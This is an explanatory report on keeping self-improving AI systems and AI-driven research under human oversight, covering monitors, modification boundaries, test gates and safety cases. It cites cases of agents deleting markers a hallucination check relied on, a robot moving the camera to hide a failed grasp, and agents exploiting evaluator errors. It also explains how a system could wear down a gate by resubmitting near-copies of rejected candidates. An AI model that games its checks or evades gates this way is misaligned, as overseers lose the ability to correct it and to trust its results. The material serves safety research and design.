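By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the others. Some of that decline may be due to wordier code, since a reviewer can have the same number of objections to a longer file. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a separate study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests produced by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review. The two studies differ on how often people skip review, perhaps because they sampled different projects, but both give reason to doubt that human scrutiny has kept up.

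### What people still control

People still make most of the decisions about direction. Anthropic found in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users typically decided what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to Claude. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning, and people choose which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

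This division may not last. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification, Infobae reports. Other researchers complained that agents still lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review.

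Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model may therefore be useful for catching bad decisions long before people would want it to take over the decisions researchers already make well.

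People can also still stop the work. After a July 2026 security incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. But restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow the whole laboratory. When OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

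Computing power and experiments limit the pace of change too, because a training run takes time however quickly an agent writes the code for it. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 for coding, 20 for experiments and 10 for human review. If coding becomes ten times faster while experiments and review take as long as before, the project takes 37 days, so the overall speed-up is only 2.7 times.

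The same calculation shows why review comes under pressure. Before automation, skipping review would have saved 10 days out of 100. Afterwards it saves 10 out of 37, more than a quarter of the schedule. Each time another part of the process speeds up, review takes up a larger share of the schedule and the temptation to loosen it grows. Unlike a meta-evolver, a laboratory can weigh the delay against safety, but competition gives it a reason to save the time.

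AI can relieve some of this pressure by helping with review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. These bugs had reached users despite the company's existing checks, so the reviewer would have added protection. But the test doesn't show how well it would replace human reviewers, or whether it would catch attempts to weaken a safeguard, since none of the bugs were such attempts.

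Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, Mint reports, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Since the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Business Today, people see roughly one in every one or two million.

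People couldn't read that many transcripts without such a filter, and 50 cases a week is few enough to examine properly. But oversight then depends on the filter, because people will rarely see the cases it fails to flag. An edit to the filter's threshold would change what overseers know about everything else, so it needs much closer human attention than an ordinary line of code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate.

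Under one proposal, independent auditors would pick a sample of the research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. A failed audit would halt any release that depended on the work. If the staff no longer understood a quarter of the pieces of research, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they no longer understood 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. No laboratory has tried this yet. Random audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous edit. If a single change among 1,000 had disabled a safety test, 17 random audits would have a 1.7% chance of selecting it, so auditors would have to examine changes to tests and monitors separately.

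## Ways to keep outer constraints out of reach, and their limits

Developers have four main ways to protect outer constraints. They can limit what the system can edit, test each change before keeping it, require approval from someone other than the proposer, and keep records that let people undo a change. Several experiments have measured the benefits of testing, but hardly any have checked whether a self-improving system can fully recover from a fault that later versions have inherited.

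### Modification boundaries

A modification boundary separates the parts a system can edit from the parts it can't. Something outside the system has to enforce it, because a program that can rewrite all of itself can't guarantee that any rule inside it will stay fixed. The simplest version is a set of read-only files, like the frozen top layer of Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a stricter version in Antahkarana, an open program for running agents. The component that improves Antahkarana's policy must submit its changes in a small format instead of code. The format covers only policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a blocked category of action. It has no term for the evaluator or for the program that checks the changes, so the component can't write an edit to either. A filter on ordinary code would have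 to recognize every forbidden edit, which is much harder.

The system may tighten its own policy without asking, but a person has to approve any change that loosens it. The software compares the old and new rules to determine whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, and ignores the proposer's description. In a demonstration, the system lowered the risk score from 0.80 to 0.59 as the trigger for a notification. The change took effect automatically after passing the tests.

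This one-way rule blocks the selection pressure towards looser limits, but a stricter setting isn't always safer. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of actions above the threshold would rise from 20% to 41%. People who had to read twice as many notifications might read each one less carefully. Because only a person can reverse the change, a system left alone for months could become so cautious that it was hardly usable.

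The rule also needs settings that can be ranked by strictness. A lower spending limit is stricter than a higher one, but a new security test may reject some programs that the old one accepted and accept some that it rejected, so it is neither stricter nor looser. It is safest to treat such a change as a loosening and send it to a person for review.

A boundary can also protect a check but leave the check's evidence exposed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent deleted the markers that its hallucination check relied on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from robotics, in which a robot could hide a slipping grasp by moving the camera, without touching the code that judges the grasp. The boundary therefore has to cover the raw measurements as well as the evaluator.

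### Testing a change before keeping it

A gate is a test that a change must pass before the system keeps it. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which one agent revised the harness of another agent, which controlled a simulated robot. Keeping every revision made the robot perform worse within a few rounds. When a revision had to beat the current version to replace it, success on held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67%.

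Testing seems to matter even more when the system can revise how it makes revisions. In VERSE, another system in the same review, an optimizer could edit its own prompts and tools as well as those of the coding agent it was improving. Without tests that ran the code, it never produced a harness that beat the original on the validation tasks. With them, it solved 41.05% of held-out tasks, compared with 39.20% for an optimizer that couldn't revise itself. Each version ran only once, so a difference of under two points could easily be luck.

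Strict gates also reject useful changes. In a simplified simulation of a pushing task, Ma and Wu found that a very cautious gate admitted none of the proposed updates, while a less cautious statistical test admitted 31.6%. In separate runs, the learner did better by adopting every update than by using either gate. Developers who want fast progress therefore have a reason to weaken their gates. The simulation measured learning but not harm, so it doesn't show how much damage a gate might prevent.

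Sometimes changes pass every test while the project as a whole fails. In one simulation study of robot skills, which Luo and colleagues also review, changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, yet the robot never completed its target task, partly because the agent had learned to exploit the evaluator's errors.

### A release gate checked over every input

Soni uses "release gate" for a set of automated tests that people write before the feature it covers. Each release has to pass the new tests and all the earlier ones, which makes it harder for a new feature to break an old guarantee unnoticed. The part of Antahkarana that accepts self-improvements has five invariants, rules that must hold for every decision:

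- The gate accepts a change only if it brings a strict, verified gain and has passed an adversarial test. A tie isn't enough.
- The component that proposes changes can't edit the criteria for accepting them.
- The system records the ancestry of every accepted change and can undo it in a single step.
- The gate accepts nothing if all the available tests are stale, because the system may have adapted to them.
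- The decision depends on externally verified correctness and never on the model's own confidence.

To check these rules, Soni built a bounded model of the gate, a simplified version with 72 possible inputs. A checking program tried all of them and found no violations. A broken checker might also report no violations, so Soni built five faulty gates, each violating one rule. The checker caught all five and produced an example of each failure.

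Soni then used the gate with a small language model on real hardware. The model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70% after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed itself. In the same run, the gate rejected a candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. The gate accepted no candidates on tasks that a capable model could already solve. The safety checks on each request took 0.021 milliseconds, while the model took about 270 milliseconds to answer, so leaving the checks out would save almost no time.

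The run is evidence that a strict gate can let a large improvement through. It is weaker evidence that the gate keeps bad changes out, because an obvious drop in accuracy and a planted candidate that merely sounded confident are fairly easy to reject. A harder case would be a change that improved accuracy but made the model less safe.

### What the bounded model leaves unproved

Checking all 72 inputs proves that the modelled gate gives the correct decision when its inputs are true. But if a faulty test reports a verified gain, a gate that follows all five rules will still accept the change.

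*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for detecting faked medical images, had a faulty test of this kind. A five-character mistake in the scoring code put the inputs in the wrong order, which made every proposed change tie with the current version. Ties counted as passes, so every proposal passed for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, and its scores looked normal. Under Soni's rule against ties, the same mistake would have been much less dangerous because the test would have rejected every proposal.

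*MedForge-RSI* recommends checking the verifier from outside. In the paper's health check, the unchanged version of the system has to reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct. If it doesn't, the system treats that round's test as unreliable.

The running software may also differ from the model. For Antahkarana's main action controls, Soni replays records of the software's actions through the model and blocks a release if the records don't fit. The check passed one million artificial records and rejected one built to bypass the controls. But replay covers only the behaviour in the records, and Soni acknowledges that containment in a specification is different from verifying the full implementation. For example, the real improver might have a route to the gate's files that the model leaves out.

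The bounded models leave out the learned parts of the system, such as the network that scores an action's risk. The results come from the project's own tests, and the accuracy gain comes from a single run. None of the five rules limits how many candidates the system can submit.

### Wearing down a gate by repetition

Suppose a gate runs each candidate 20 times and admits it if no trial shows an unsafe action. A candidate that acts unsafely 6% of the time passes with probability

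0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

If the system submits ten such candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.29)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

A meta-evolver could undermine the gate without editing it or making it break its rule. It could do this by changing only the evolution strategy, Σ, for example by submitting many near-copies of a high-scoring candidate that the gate had rejected.

Running 86 trials per candidate lowers the chance of admitting any of the ten to below 5%. For 1,000 such candidates, 160 trials each are enough to stay below 5%. But more trials also reject more candidates that people might be willing to accept. A candidate with an unsafe-action rate of only 1% passes 20 trials 82% of the time, 86 trials 42% and 160 trials 20%. Rarer faults also need far more testing. If the ten candidates acted unsafely 0.6% of the time instead of 6%, the gate would need 877 trials for each to keep the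 chance of admitting any below about 5%.

Often nobody knows in advance how many candidates there will be. The gate can then divide a fixed allowance for error among them. With a total allowance of 5%, candidate number n could receive

5% / (n(n + 1))

These shares never add up to more than 5%. At a 6% unsafe-action rate, the gate would need 60 trials for the first candidate, 125 for the tenth and 272 for the thousandth. The counter has to be outside the editable region, because a system that could reset it would get the easier early tests again.

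These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the gate recognizes every unsafe action it sees, but real checkers make mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images, and a verifier checked the answers over five rounds of revision. Among cases that began with a wrong answer, the cumulative false acceptance rate reached 87.67%. A better verifier reduced it to 42.72%, still far too high for a safety gate.

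### Keeping the reachable family bounded

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give a condition under which repeated testing doesn't make a gate less reliable, in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They study a learner that can choose the best model of a given kind and also change which kinds of model it considers. Its reachable family is the set of all models it could end up with under its own rules for self-modification.

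In their example, a learner uses a polynomial to sort numbers into two groups. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 different numbers. If the learner raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score, it can eventually fit all its training examples, even if their labels are random. A perfect score would then be no evidence that it could label a new number correctly.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for these polynomials. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from a limited number of examples comes with a guarantee, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

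VC(reachable family) ≤ K

for some finite K. The limit has to apply to the whole family together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a long series of simple models can collectively fit almost anything.

They turn the condition into an admission rule with two requirements. The new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. Its error on the validation data must also be lower than the old version's by at least

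2ε + τ

Here ε is a limit on how far any model in the family's measured error is likely to be from its true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement that people want to accept. In the worst case, the old version's true error is ε lower than measured and the new version's is ε higher. The margin of 2ε covers both differences, so each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most ten changes.

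Because ε covers every model in the family at once, the learner can test any number of candidates on the same validation data, but people have to fix the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the data.

The rule is hard to use for systems that write arbitrary code. If a meta-evolver can write any program of up to 10,000 bytes, there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, and a standard bound for finite families requires about 11 million validation tasks to keep ε at 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the meta-evolver can only set 20 on/off switches, there are about a million combinations, and about 3,500 tasks are enough. A narrow modification boundary therefore makes testing much more informative. These are worst-case figures, and learning systems often do well with far less data than these bounds require.

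The theorem also assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but an agent that changes its behaviour may encounter new kinds of task. It concerns learning rather than safety, so a bounded family can still contain dangerous programs. Wang and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on "gate integrity", meaning that the learner must not be able to weaken the gate, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect it.

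### A saved verifier that was usually wrong

Running many trials helps little if the program that judges them is wrong. In one run of *SEAR* (2026), a simulated robotics experiment, an agent using a Claude Opus model had no outside judge and wrote its own verifier to detect whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts. Only three of those attempts failed, and in all three nothing had moved, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place.

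The verifier reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong on 91% of them. The robot stopped when the verifier reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also recorded the verifier's judgment in its memory as settled, so all its later sessions started from the same mistake. That run succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without that verifier. Runs in this experiment often differed by chance, so the verifier may not account for the whole gap.

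The agent tested the verifier on too few cases, and nothing in the system required it to test again, so this could happen without the agent cheating. A person who checked two of the reported successes at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that developers may use the same verifier to choose training data, rank systems, supply rewards and decide whether an action can go ahead. One such error can affect all four uses and look like a correct result in each.

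### Separating proposal from approval

One safeguard is to give the component that proposes a change no control over whether the change takes effect. Luo and colleagues recommend giving the proposer only the file, network and tool access it needs for the current experiment. A separate service keeps the emergency stop, the safety limits and the power to release a new version.

RegenHarness, a robot system in their review, follows a similar plan. A change must preserve the safety rules, pass tests for lost abilities, improve a measure that people chose in advance, and be authorized for release. The updater can't weaken these requirements. The designers have used the system on a four-legged robot, but they haven't measured how much the rules improved its revisions.

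Separation depends more on what each decision relies on than on how many people or programs take part. Luo and colleagues say that the same people can propose, approve, run and judge a change, as long as these steps don't all rely on one component that the system can alter. But two agents may offer little protection if both rely on the same faulty measurement. An independent approver who relied on the saved verifier in *SEAR* would have approved the same false successes.

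Soni adds a check on the proposer's understanding. Each proposal to change Antahkarana's policy has to include a prediction of its effect on a set of recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the measured effect differs from the prediction. This can expose a side effect that the proposer's summary left out. It won't stop a harmful change whose effects on the recorded cases are easy to predict.

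People who have to approve every proposal may stop looking closely. Luo and colleagues suggest asking for human attention when an action can't be undone, the situation is unfamiliar, measurements disagree, or a proposal would change a safety component. This requires a reliable way to recognize such cases, which the system must also be unable to edit.

### Provenance and rollback

Provenance is a record of where each change came from. Luo and colleagues say it should include the model that generated the change, the prompt or memory it used, the exact edit, the versions of the data and evaluator, the test results, and the decision. To roll back a faulty part, people also have to restore compatible versions of the parts that work with it. For example, an old control program may not work with a newer memory format.

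Rollback works best when people find the fault before anything has built on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave a hyperagent poisoned tasks with self-signed security certificates, which software normally refuses to trust. The tasks led it to add a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

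The effect of the bad tasks therefore persisted after they were removed. Deleting the instruction may not have raised scores on the clean benchmark, because an agent that skips a security check can still get full marks if no task tests for security.

People could at least find that instruction by reading the agent's prompt. Gong and colleagues point to research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that never mention the trait. If a faulty version had generated training data for a later model, the later model might still have the fault even after people deleted the faulty version and found nothing suspicious in the data. They would need the provenance record to know which models to retest.

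One solution is to discard the faulty version and all its descendants. If a fault enters at round 40 and people discover it at round 100, going back to round 39 removes the fault from the saved system but loses 61 rounds of changes, perhaps including security fixes. It also doesn't affect data or tools that other systems have already copied.

Repairing the descendants would save more of the work, but it is hard to show that the repair is complete. Chen and colleagues point out that a recovery has to hold wherever the bad influence could become active again, while one successful example is enough to prove that an attack works. They found little evidence about repairing descendants or about what happens once self-improvement resumes. A repaired system could pass its tests and later relearn the fault from an uncorrected memory. A proper trial would therefore have to let the system keep changing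 itself and then test it again.

### Who may amend the constraints

The hardest objection to all these safeguards is that fixed constraints go out of date. Suppose a robot's first grasping test only checks whether the object has left the table. Once the robot can lift objects reliably, it might start lifting them faster by squeezing hard enough to break them, and it would still pass the old test. If the test were protected from every change, no one could correct this flaw.

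Luo and colleagues distinguish a better measurement from a different goal. Adding a force sensor to a lifting test helps it measure what people wanted from the start, a secure lift without damage. Redefining success to reward speed despite damage changes the goal. They recommend stating, with every update to an evaluator, which requirements remain the same and which previously missed failures the evaluator now detects.

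Somebody still has to decide whether the update is acceptable. There are three main arrangements.

| Who amends the constraint | How a change takes effect | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | People find the problem and write the new rule | The system doesn't influence the wording or the decision | It is slow, and people may miss new kinds of failure |
| People, on the system's proposal | The system drafts a rule and people accept or reject it | The system may find problems that people missed | People may rely on the system's account or approve out of habit |
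| The system, under an external anchor | The new rule has to do better on trusted cases that the system can't edit | It is fast, and a proposal has to work as well as sound good | It protects only what the trusted cases measure |

*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, comes close to the third arrangement. In each round, either a model or the researchers proposed one edit. A mechanical check rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, such as those that named a task or benchmark. The system kept an edit only if its verifiers then agreed more often with the official labels on validation tasks. It kept four edits in 32 rounds. The researchers' own ideas had to pass the same test. This is sensible because people can also be wrong about what will improve a verifier.

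An anchor can also reject a proposal that a person who read only its description could easily approve. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a system proposed two new criteria for its verifier: whether an answer supported its claims or admitted uncertainty, and whether it acknowledged its limitations. The new verifier, which also combined its scores in a new way, had an average accuracy score of −0.02 on the selection cases, compared with 0.375 for the current one, so the system kept the current verifier.

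This is only one example, and the four edits in *Veritas* are also a small sample. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed set of ground-truth cases to judge new evaluators. The results from these systems don't establish that their anchors would remain adequate over years of self-improvement. Trusted cases become less informative when a system repeatedly uses its results on them to choose among candidates.

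An anchor also works only for questions that have correct answers. Researchers can test a new security checker on programs they know to be secure or insecure. But no such set of programs can determine how much money an agent may spend, who may read its logs, or who has the authority to shut it down. People have to decide how much risk and power to accept in each case.

The best arrangement therefore depends on the constraint. A system with a good anchor could reasonably replace its own measurement tools, because a mistake would often produce a wrong answer on a trusted case. The system can propose changes to the rules on reach, admission, records, and reversal, but people should decide on them and should also have evidence the system didn't produce. Only people should amend the anchor and the rules about who may amend everything else, since control over those would give the system indirect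 control over the rest.

This division would leave some constraints out of date while people considered a change. In the meantime, the system could use a stricter setting, as Soni's one-way rule allows. To prevent needless caution from building up, the stricter setting could expire after a month unless someone renewed it. The system would then return to a setting people had already approved.

### Safety cases before training continues

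In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing to train the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. Nuclear and railway engineers have used safety cases for decades.

A safety case goes beyond a gate's test of a change, because developers must also explain why passing that test is a good enough reason to proceed. If a safety case is a condition for training, training stops unless the developers can make a convincing argument, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

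The case for a training run might include the claim that the model can't weaken the tests that determine whether training continues. A check like the one over 72 inputs could support part of that claim by showing that the gate follows its rules. The developers would need separate evidence that the inputs are accurate, that the installed software matches the checked model of the gate, and that repeated submissions can't gradually weaken the gate. Writing out the argument makes it easier to see which evidence is missing.

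Training also changes the system that the safety case describes, so a sound case can go out of date during the run. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which versions of each component people have checked, and marking checks as stale when a component they depend on changes. In a safety case, replacing a monitor would then reopen every claim that relied on the old one, and training would wait until someone had rechecked those claims.

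The outcome of a safety case also depends on who judges it. A developer that judges its own case has a commercial reason to be lenient. If the model under review helped write the argument or analyse the evidence, the proposal and its approval may again rely on the same model. A safety case would be a much stronger safeguard if independent reviewers could examine the raw evidence and had the authority to keep training stopped.
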